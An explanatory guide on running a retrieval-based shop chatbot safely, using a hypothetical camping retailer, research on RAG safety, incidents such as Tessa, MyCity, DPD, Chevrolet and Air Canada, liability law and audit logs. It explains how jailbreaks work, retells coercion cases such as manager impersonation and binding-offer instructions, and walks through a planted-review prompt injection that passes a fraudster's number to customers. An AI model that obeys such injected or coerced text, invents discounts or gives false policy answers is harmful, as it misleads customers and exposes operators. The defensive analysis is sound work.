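| Length of each message | Long documents and code files | Blocks customers who paste in long emails |
| Length of each reply | Essays and programs in one piece | Visitors can ask for the rest in parts |
| Total tokens per conversation | Long coding sessions | Visitors can start a new conversation |
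| Messages per visitor per hour | Simple automated use | Resellers spread requests over many addresses |
| Total spending per day | An unlimited bill | An attacker can use up the day's budget |

A cap on reply length alone can increase costs. If Northbeck limits replies to 500 tokens, a visitor can still get a 2,000-token program in four parts. The model has to process the system prompt, the retrieved passages and any earlier parts for each new part, so the program costs about 2.2 cents instead of 1.2. The cap still makes free use more tedious, but Northbeck should combine it with a total limit for each conversation.

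The daily spending cap is the only limit that guarantees a maximum loss. Northbeck's normal bill is about $5 a day, so a cap of $15 would leave room for a busy weekend. But a reseller sending one request per second would reach the cap in about 20 minutes, and customers would have no chatbot until the next day.

Northbeck can avoid a complete shutdown by reacting in stages. At $8, the software could alert an employee and ask new visitors to prove they are human. At $15, it could stop calling the language model and show links to the most relevant pages instead, since searching for them costs almost nothing. The human check will annoy some customers, but only on days with unusual activity.

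## Harmful answers from a chatbot built for a narrow purpose

Spending caps limit what a visitor can cost Northbeck, but they don't stop a reply from hurting someone. Whether a reply counts as harmful depends on two sets of rules. The model maker's safety rules apply to everyone who rents the model and forbid things like weapon instructions. The operator's own rules are usually stricter because they take account of what the chatbot is for and who uses it. For example, a general-purpose chatbot may give dieting tips to an adult who asks for them, but a charity for people with eating disorders can't let its chatbot do so.

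### Who gets hurt

The table places five possible replies from Northbeck's chatbot, using the rules a typical model maker might have.

| Reply | Maker's rules | Northbeck's rules | Who may be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a bomb | Forbidden | Forbidden | Other people |
| A threatening message to a named neighbour | Forbidden | Forbidden | The neighbour |
| A crude joke about Northbeck's customers | Often allowed | Forbidden | Mainly Northbeck |
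| A confident diagnosis of a visitor's rash | General health information allowed | Forbidden | The visitor |
| Advice that a gas stove is safe in a closed tent | Subject allowed | Subject allowed, answer wrong | Everyone in the tent |

The last reply could kill someone, because a stove in a closed tent can produce a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. Northbeck doesn't want its chatbot to give that answer, but no rule about subjects or tone would prevent it.

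Professional advice is the hardest kind of answer to classify as harmful or acceptable. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) sorted harmful requests into 16 categories based on OpenAI's policy, including the unauthorised practice of law. They note that answering a legal question may not break that rule if the chatbot's documents are legal statutes. The operator therefore has to decide which professional advice is acceptable for its chatbot.

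How much a successful attack matters also depends on who is hurt. Someone who spends an hour getting the chatbot to insult them is barely harmed, and Northbeck suffers only if the screenshot spreads. Bomb instructions could hurt other people, but a person who wants them can download an open model, so a camping chatbot adds little to the danger. The customer who asks about the stove has done nothing unusual and trusts the answer because it comes from the shop.

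### Why jailbreaks work

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) attribute failures of safety training to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, two ideas from earlier research on jailbreaks.

Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can make them compete by writing a harmful request that the model can refuse only by breaking off a story, ignoring a format or contradicting an earlier reply. The model then sometimes complies.

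Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities cover more forms of text than its safety training did. A model may understand a request in a rare language or unusual encoding but have learned to refuse only ordinary versions of it. The requests for system prompts as configuration files probably worked for the same reason.

A narrow deployment removes some of these openings. Northbeck's topic rule excludes both bomb instructions and essays, so the model can refuse without judging whether a request is dangerous. A cap on conversation length also makes it harder for attackers to approach a harmful subject gradually. But the topic rule doesn't help with harmful questions about camping, and disguised requests often get past it.

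Retrieved passages can also stop a tuned jailbreak from working. An and colleagues took 50 harmful questions that Llama-3-8B refused both with and without documents. They then used two programs to search for text that would make the model comply when added to each question. The added text worked well without documents, but most of it failed once the software inserted retrieved passages. Tuning the text with the passages in place helped, but the gain was limited because the text also changed which passages the search returned. Both programs needed full access to the model, which visitors to Northbeck's site don't have.

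### Whether retrieval makes a model less safe

An and colleagues tested whether models are safer when they answer from an encyclopedia than from memory, using 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models. For each question, a keyword search picked five passages from English Wikipedia, and the model was instructed to use only those. An automatic judge, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows results for seven of the models. The overall figures are weighted averages of the study's separate rates for safe and harmful passages.

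| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With documents | With documents judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. A harmful answer appeared in 5.3% of the retrieved sets, and about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with documents judged safe. Gemma-7B appeared unaffected because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

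An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when its documents were safe. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, against its instructions. The researchers suspect that this happens because a request to summarise passages doesn't resemble the requests in safety training, and because relevant documents make the subject seem acceptable. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

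### Later tests of the same question

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied the documents more systematically in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer, and chose the documents themselves so that search quality would not affect the results. The table shows how often the models gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

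| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents without it | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

Three automatic judges separately rated whether the answers were harmful. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained what the visitor wanted. With related documents that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. The idea that safe documents make models dangerous holds only for some models. The two studies also used different kinds of question. A model can comply with a broad request from memory, but a question about a specific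 fact in Wikipedia is harder to answer without the right page.

Models gave the fewest harmful answers with unrelated documents, partly because they replied that the passages did not contain the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish this from a refusal on safety grounds. Such a reply gives no protection if a later search finds the information, and it does not warn the visitor that the act is dangerous.

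Nawal and colleagues found that relevant pages had a stronger effect, even when the pages argued against the harmful act. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests along with web pages, and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Relevant, opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Relevant, directly enables it | 2.91 |
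| Unrelated | 1.72 |

In one case, Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after it was given a page of instructions for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and reporting. When the researchers masked words specific to the harmful subject in such pages, the models refused again, which suggests that the subject matter had prompted them to use information they already contained.

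Opposing pages had much less effect on most of the six closed models. Scores rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The experiment also pushed the models harder than a shop's search would, because each request told the model to open a page and carry out the harmful task based on it. Every closed model whose version is stated dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

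These experiments suggest that retrieval is most dangerous when the index covers the same subject as the harmful request. Someone who asks Northbeck's chatbot about poisons will mostly retrieve passages about tents, the kind of unrelated text that did the least harm, whereas a pesticide supplier's index would return passages about poisons. Northbeck's weak spot is its pages on gas and fuel. It should test the chatbot on dangerous questions about those subjects with the index connected, because a model's published safety scores usually come from tests without documents.

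### Tessa

Some of the best-known harmful answers came from chatbots that nobody had attacked. If a chatbot still gives the harmful answer when someone asks the question plainly, as an honest visitor would, coercion was not the cause and defences against manipulation won't prevent it.

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, promoted in 2023 while closing its telephone helpline. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023), the researchers who designed Tessa had limited it to prewritten replies. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. When she asked for more detail, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit.

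Such advice would be unremarkable on many websites, and a model maker has little reason to forbid it. But it could make an illness worse for Tessa's users, and it broke NEDA's policy. On 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added a feature that generated new answers. Its chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. Either way, the public was using a different chatbot from the one the researchers had tested. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) note in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* that Tessa had reduced young women's concerns about weight and shape in a randomised trial. They know of no public use of it since 2023.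 In October 2026 the help menu on NEDA's website listed a screening tool and a way to find treatment, but no chatbot.

### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages, according to THE CITY (2024), a local news organisation. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips and told landlords they could reject tenants because of their source of income. The chatbot also said shops could refuse cash, which a city law forbids.

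A business owner who followed this advice could break the law, and it would also hurt the workers and tenants, who never used the chatbot. The replies contained no abuse or dangerous instructions for a safety filter to catch. They show that an index of official pages doesn't guarantee correct answers.

The city kept the chatbot online, added a warning not to treat its replies as legal advice, and improved some answers. It also seems to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, as reported in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down.

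The warning left business owners to check every answer, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save them. Even a low error rate matters at Northbeck's scale. Suppose 1,000 of its 50,000 monthly replies concern the safe use of stoves and gas. If 1% of those are wrong, ten customers a month get potentially dangerous advice without anyone attacking the chatbot. Northbeck should write test questions with known answers and repeat them whenever it or a supplier changes the model, the index or the software. Even 100 test questions could easily miss an error that occurs in 1% of replies, so testing alone is not enough for the most dangerous subjects.

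### The model's own training

The model maker's safety training is the first defence. It makes a large difference and takes Northbeck no extra work. Even when given documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the harmful questions, compared with 37% for Mistral-7B V0.3. The models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them too, so an operator can use ordinary safety results to shortlist models before testing them with its own index.

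However, this training follows the maker's rules. It doesn't include a charity's policy on dieting advice, and the model can't learn New York's law on cash payments from it.

### Moderating questions and replies

A moderation filter is a guard classifier that detects harmful content rather than off-topic requests. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the models' replies. With this filter in place, 5.1% of attempts still produced a harmful reply when the model had read a page, and 3.6% when it had not. The filter also wrongly blocked 21–25% of harmless replies. Every request in this test was harmful, so the filter should wrongly block a far smaller share of replies to ordinary questions, such as those about tents.

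Retrieved text can cause errors in the filter as well as the chatbot. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of questions, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. When the guards checked replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed. A single passage caused much of the problem, and asking the guards to reason harder or to allow for the extra text made little difference.

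Northbeck can avoid most of this by having the guard check the visitor's message before the search, and then check the reply with that message but without the passages. The guard would still miss polite, well-written mistakes such as MyCity's. A general filter can also be too strict for a specialised site, as Llama Guard 3 was with the biomedical chatbot.

### Answers limited to the retrieved text

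Telling the model to use only the retrieved passages is easy, but in the experiment by An and colleagues it barely changed the rate of unsafe answers compared with letting the models use their own knowledge too.

They also tested how well the models followed this instruction, using 445 harmless questions paired with unrelated passages. A model that relied only on the passages should have answered none correctly. Phi-3 Medium answered 29% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although GPT-4o followed the instruction closely, it still gave more unsafe answers with documents than without them.

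For a few subjects, Northbeck could bypass the model and display the relevant passage word for word. A customer who asks about using a stove in a tent would see the manufacturer's own warning. This prevents the model from inventing or distorting the advice, but it doesn't help if the search returns the manual for another stove or the page is out of date.

### Fixed replies and handover to people

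Northbeck could also use fixed replies for problems other than burned hands. JEM, the eating-disorder chatbot that Sharp and colleagues evaluated, uses them throughout. If a visitor types something that suggests suicide or self-harm, JEM leaves the normal conversation and shows the country's 24-hour crisis services. A button for urgent help leads to the same contacts, and JEM also shows crisis contacts when it can't interpret a message. Users reported no adverse events in the first six months in Australia or Canada, but the service was anonymous and someone who came to harm might never have reported it.

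The weak point is recognising when a fixed reply is needed. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa cheerfully praised their great qualities. Northbeck should therefore set its detector to risk false alarms rather than miss a cry for help, because a customer who is "dying to try" a new tent can ignore an emergency number, but someone in crisis could die if the detector fails to react.

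A person can deal with cases that no fixed text covers. In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose automated customer service, offer customers a person instead, and keep the automated systems from giving irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Northbeck's chatbot could hand over a complicated question about a faulty stove during office hours, and this would work well. At night there may be nobody to take over, so its fixed replies on burns, gas leaks and carbon monoxide need to include the emergency number and enough advice to act on immediately.

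## Embarrassing the operator, and statements that may bind it

A reply from Northbeck's chatbot can damage the company without endangering anyone. A crude joke about its customers does little harm if only one user sees it, but a screenshot may reach a million people under Northbeck's logo. In an *embarrassment attack*, the attacker wants a reply that carries the operator's name and that other people will see.

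Unlike someone using the chatbot for free, a visitor making this attack wants an audience. Someone who asks for a Python program to run needs that program, but a visitor who only wants to post the result can use any silly program, a poem or an insult.

Some replies can also cost the operator money even if only the visitor sees them. A visitor who gets the chatbot to promise a refund may try to hold Northbeck to it.

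### Four screenshots

The definition gives these results for four cases at Northbeck.

| Case | Coerced? | Real reply? | Seen by others? | Embarrassment attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poem insulting Northbeck, posted without the request that produced it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong answer about refunds, posted by a disappointed customer | No | Yes | Yes | No, an error |
| An edited image of a reply that never existed | No | No | Yes | No, a forgery |
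| The same poem, which the visitor keeps to themselves | Yes | Yes | No | No, only a prompt injection |

Cropping out the request makes words that a visitor asked for look unprompted. People who see the first three screenshots online can't tell which kind each one is, but Northbeck can if it kept a record of the conversation. The difference matters because better defences against manipulation would help only with the coerced poem. The wrong answer needs a correction, and no change to the chatbot would prevent the forgery.

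### Coerced replies at DPD and Chevrolet of Watsonville

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, tried to trace a parcel through the chatbot of the delivery company DPD. It failed to connect him with a person, according to Fortune (2024), so he asked it for a joke. He then asked for a haiku about DPD and the names of better delivery firms. The chatbot called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and swore when he asked it to.

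TechInformed reports that DPD confirmed the replies were real and blamed an error after a system update. DPD immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. The chatbot swore because a customer told it to, although an update may well have removed a restriction. Beauchamp's screenshots showed his requests, and his post had nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends. As the story spread, accounts of it tended to omit the requests. HRD's headline, *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*, doesn't mention them. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the swearing to the update.

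A month earlier, a car buyer named White was looking at the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, and noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. White asked it for a Python script to see how general it was, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Screenshots of the exchange spread, and other people visited the site to get screenshots of their own.

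One user, Chris Bakke, instructed a car dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then got it to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a car that Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* prices at $76,000. The dealership removed the chatbot and did not honour the deal.

Colin Fraser got a much more believable offer from the same chatbot. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to make. The chatbot then offered a 2020 Chevrolet Trax for $17,300, about 7% below the original price of $18,633, although the extras included a luxury weekend at a resort.

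### An uncoerced error at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy excluded applications made after travel.

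Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. The claim amounted to *negligent misrepresentation*, a false or misleading statement made without reasonable care that causes someone a loss. Rivers found that the claim met all five elements of negligent misrepresentation.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
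|---|---|
| Air Canada owed them a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own web page contradicted it, and an employee had admitted to "misleading words" |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | They had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
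| They lost money as a result | They would not have flown at short notice at full fare |

Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it a "remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. Later accounts often present Rivers's inference about a separate entity as the airline's own words.

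Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages and C$161.14 in interest and fees. (Two slips in the decision's arithmetic seem to have left the award C$20 short. The tickets cost C$1,640.36 in total, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced fares would have come to C$969.48, not C$979.48.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the case is weak evidence about errors by modern language models. Its reasoning still applies to them, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

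Most errors that chatbots make without being coerced are merely awkward. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports one at a British bank. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking to shoppers about its mother. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Woolworths traced this to text that people had written to make Olive more personable. Later tests of Olive also found unclear or wrong prices, a more serious problem for a shop, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots*.

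### Disputed screenshots from McDonald's and Chipotle

In spring 2026 many people posted that McDonald's customer service chatbot would debug Python code for free. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the company's side believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. This account comes from only one side, but the reused image supports it. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), an article for the security company NeuralTrust, nevertheless presents the story as fact.

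Chipotle's case is less clear. In March a post showed Pepper, the restaurant chain's chatbot, writing code. A spokesperson told CIO that someone had "Photoshopped" the post, and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. But Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, reports that a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server and used the connection as a free language model. Wright also reports that another developer, Rob Dezendorf, built the connection into a coding tool, and that Chipotle then changed its product to prevent such use.

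Wright agrees that Pepper was built on older conversation software, launched in 2020, which fits part of Chipotle's denial. The viral image may also have been fake even if Pepper could write code. But the claim that Pepper could not code looks doubtful, because Chipotle would have had little reason to change a product that couldn't do what the developers were using it for. An operator has an interest in denying such reports, so Chipotle's denial would carry more weight if a record of the conversations supported it.

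### What the press can't show about frequency

Publicised incidents are a poor guide to how often chatbots embarrass their operators, because news sites choose stories that are funny or alarming, and refusals are seldom either. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* is an exception. It reports failed attempts to repeat the Chevrolet trick elsewhere.

Calculating how often chatbots embarrass their operators also requires the total number of conversations, which a count of famous cases doesn't include. DPD, for example, said it had run its AI element successfully for years before Beauchamp's complaint. Forgeries and copies distort the count too. A list compiled from news reports and company blogs could include the McDonald's story, perhaps more than once, but would omit any embarrassing reply that nobody posted.

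Northbeck can get a better estimate from its own logs. If an employee reads 1,000 randomly chosen replies and finds no embarrassing ones, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 (for a sample of n, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n). At 50,000 replies a month, up to 150 could still be embarrassing. Northbeck can't tell from the logs how many would become public.

### From a chatbot's statement to the operator's liability

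The case for holding operators responsible can be put in four steps:

1. The operator offers the chatbot to customers, under its own name, as a source of information.
2. Customers can't see which of the chatbot's statements the operator has approved.
3. They may therefore reasonably treat an ordinary statement as the operator's own.
4. If they lose money by relying on it, the operator should bear the loss, because it chose the chatbot and could have tested it.

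This is close to the tribunal's reasoning in Moffatt's case. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa reaches a similar conclusion through *apparent authority*, a doctrine from the law on employees and other representatives. If a business leads a reasonable customer to believe that its representative can do something, it can be bound when the representative does it, even if it had privately forbidden it. Under this doctrine, a line in Northbeck's system prompt forbidding discounts would not protect the company, since customers can't see it.

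The two legal routes lead to different remedies. Damages for negligent misrepresentation put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. Bakke had not paid for anything, so he had no loss to recover. To get the car, he would have had to show, through apparent authority, that the chatbot had made a contract on the dealership's behalf.

### Offers too good to rely on

The main objection is that a customer who has coaxed an obvious mistake out of a chatbot can't claim to have relied on it. Under contract law in many countries, a buyer can't enforce an offer that they knew, or must have known, was a mistake. Bakke's deal fails on that ground, because nobody expects to buy a new car for a dollar and Bakke had dictated the sentence that called the offer binding.

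The objection depends on how believable the offer was and on how the customer obtained it. Fraser's price was believable, but he got it by pretending to be a manager. Moffatt asked an honest question and received a plausible answer. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reported that a car dealer had withdrawn its chatbot's offer because it was too good. If an outsider finds an offer reasonable, the dealer will have trouble showing that the customer must have known it was a mistake.

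A British shop owner's account falls between these cases. The owner posted it anonymously on the Reddit forum LegalAdviceUK on 6 February 2026, and Hinojosa cites the post. The owner's chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had worked well for over six months before a customer spent an hour with it. According to the owner's account in dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the customer got the chatbot to demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The chatbot invented a code for 25% off, then raised the discount to 80%.

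The checkout rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments box. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to go to the small claims court and gave the owner three days to respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. The owner later refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

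If the account is accurate, the customer had a weak case. An 80% discount is unusual, the hour of flattery suggests that the customer knew the chatbot wasn't meant to give it, and the checkout's refusal was a clear warning. The refund also left little or no loss to claim. A customer who had simply asked about offers and received the 25% code would have a much stronger case, even though the chatbot would have had no more authority to give it, because shops often give discounts of that size.

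### How far Moffatt's case reaches

Moffatt's case is well known, but it has little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools.

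More than two years later, lawyers were still relying on it. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), published in November, says that the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales but that they would probably approach a similar dispute in the same way. It calls AI litigation an emerging area and says it is unsettled how much oversight a generative chatbot needs, who is responsible when an outside firm supplies it, and which warnings are effective.

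In Australia, a chatbot that denies shoppers a remedy they are entitled to, or promises too much on refunds or discounts, may also expose the retailer to a claim of misleading or deceptive conduct under consumer law, according to Inside Retail. The country's consumer regulator has warned that misleading AI answers could lead to enforcement action and significant penalties.

### Letting only code make promises

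The British shop's checkout compared the code with real offers, so the order did not go through automatically at 80% off. But the chatbot could still promise a discount in its replies, and that was enough to cause a dispute.

Northbeck should therefore control what the chatbot promises as well as what the customer pays. If the server already calculates each discount in code, to keep the limit out of the system prompt, it can also record every offer with a number and an expiry date and display it in a separate box. The chatbot's own text would then never contain an offer. The server can also check any sum of money or percentage in a reply against the product database and current promotions, and hold back the reply if nothing matches.

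The method also suits shops that want to bargain. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes Nibble, a chatbot that haggles with customers for online sellers. A model can haggle while code decides every price.

A chatbot's statements about policies are harder to control than its statements about prices because it has to explain the policies. A number check wouldn't have caught Air Canada's error if "90 days" appeared somewhere in the airline's rules. Northbeck could show the relevant paragraph of its returns policy word for word beside the answer. That would help customers notice a contradiction, but after Moffatt's case Northbeck shouldn't count on it as a legal defence.

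### Checking replies for brand damage

An output check for embarrassing content has to run before the reply appears, because a visitor can take a screenshot even if the reply is removed a second later. A word list will catch most swearing, but catching a polite poem about how useless Northbeck is requires a classifier trained to recognise insults to the operator, praise for competitors, political opinions and claims that something is legally binding.

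Such a check can misfire, as it did when Virgin Money's chatbot objected to a word in the bank's own name, which almost any customer might type. Northbeck would do better to check only the chatbot's words, not the customer's. It should also try the check on real complaints, because the check might flag an apology for a "terrible delivery" as an insult to the company. When the check blocks a reply, the software should show a neutral sentence and an offer to contact staff, rather than a scolding that the customer could also post.

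Beauchamp turned to jokes after failing to reach a person, so a working handover to staff might have prevented the DPD episode more simply than any filter.

### Logs as evidence

Anyone can forge a chatbot's reply by editing the text of the web page in their browser and taking a screenshot. To show that a screenshot is forged, Northbeck needs a complete record of what its chatbot wrote.

Northbeck can search its logs for the alleged reply, but outsiders have to trust that it hasn't deleted anything. The authentication codes that protect a conversation against tampering by visitors don't solve this problem, because Northbeck holds the key and could produce a valid code for any text. Linking the records makes later changes visible. For record number i, with time tᵢ and message mᵢ (including its role and conversation number), the server computes

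hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the last one of the day covers every earlier record. Northbeck sends that last fingerprint each evening to an outside service, which signs it with the date. If Northbeck later removes or alters one of those records, recomputing the chain will no longer produce the signed fingerprint.

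This shows that Northbeck didn't rewrite its records after the screenshot appeared, which is far more persuasive than a bare denial. However, it can't prove that the company logged every conversation in the first place.

The operator can use the same logs to show that a real reply was coerced, but only if they contain everything the model received, including any forged system messages. The plugin dashboards that Kaya and colleagues examined left those messages out.

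Moffatt had a screenshot, but the airline supplied neither the contract terms it relied on nor any evidence of the correct bereavement fare. Rivers therefore rejected its contractual defence and accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare. The decision came 15 months after the conversation, so a log that Northbeck deletes after 30 days would be no use in a similar dispute. Keeping logs longer creates a privacy risk, because customers type personal details into the chat. Northbeck could delete routine conversations early and keep those that mention refunds, discounts or injuries.

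### Disclaimers

A warning that the chatbot may make mistakes is easy to add, and Business Law Today advises companies to tell consumers about any limitations, but the warning's legal effect is uncertain. Moffatt's case didn't settle the question because Air Canada never produced its terms. Low, replying to Hedley, wondered whether the terms included a clause limiting the agreement to the written contract, and whether a court would uphold such a clause against a consumer. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let businesses rely on boilerplate disclaimers, since the chatbot speaks in the business's voice and customers have good reason to trust it.

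A specific notice, such as "This chatbot can't agree discounts. Only the price at checkout is valid", is probably much more useful than a general warning that every answer might be wrong. It tells customers what the chatbot has no authority to do, so it is less reasonable for them to believe otherwise. Customers can't act on the general warning without checking everything themselves. Neither notice will stop a screenshot from spreading, but Northbeck should put the specific one beside the text box, where customers will see it before they rely on an answer.

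### A prepared response

Northbeck will have little time to investigate once a screenshot spreads, so it should decide in advance who can switch off the model, who searches the logs and who speaks for the company. The website can still offer ordinary search while the chatbot is off.

The reply should depend on what the logs show. If the visitor coerced the chatbot, Northbeck can say what the visitor asked for, without publishing their personal details. If the conversation was forged, Northbeck should deny only what it has checked. "We have no record of this conversation" would have been safer for Chipotle than a statement about everything Pepper could or couldn't do. If the chatbot made an error on its own, an apology and a correction are usually enough. At Virgin Money, an employee replied to the customer's post, said that improvements were planned and answered the original question.

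When a chatbot's believable error has cost a customer money, paying is often cheaper than disputing the claim. Air Canada offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, then fought a claim for C$880 and became the standard example of chatbot liability. Northbeck could let support staff honour any plausible promise that costs less than, say, £200 without asking a manager.

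## Text planted in the documents the chatbot reads

An attacker could make Northbeck's chatbot give a fraudster's phone number to a customer who asked an honest question. The attacker only has to write something that the software later indexes, and may never open the chat window. Researchers call an index *poisoned* once an attacker has planted text in it.

Planted text can contain instructions or false facts. A review containing an instruction to recommend a rival's tents is an indirect prompt injection. If a review instead gives a false number for Northbeck's refunds line, a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. A model that applied the instruction hierarchy perfectly would ignore the instruction but still repeat the false number, because it is meant to answer from the retrieved text.

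### From a posted review to a reply

The attack with the phone number could go like this:

1. In March, the fraudster posts a five-star review on a tent's product page. It praises the tent, describes an easy return and gives a phone number for refunds.
2. On its next visit, the plugin's page reader collects the review without the box and stars that marked it as a customer's opinion.
3. When the software splits the page, the review may end up in the same chunk as Northbeck's own product description.
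4. In June, a customer asks how to get a refund for the tent. The review is about the same subject, so the search returns its chunk.
5. The software adds the chunk to the context, and the model gives the customer the fraudster's number as if it were Northbeck's.

One plugin that Kaya and colleagues examined can copy the page a visitor is viewing into the chatbot's context, so instructions planted in a review on that page could affect the chatbot as soon as the review appears.

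*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that defences which inspect only the visitor's message can't detect this attack. Besides reviews, attackers could use support threads, guest blog posts, community wikis or social media feeds that the site displays.

### How many shops are exposed

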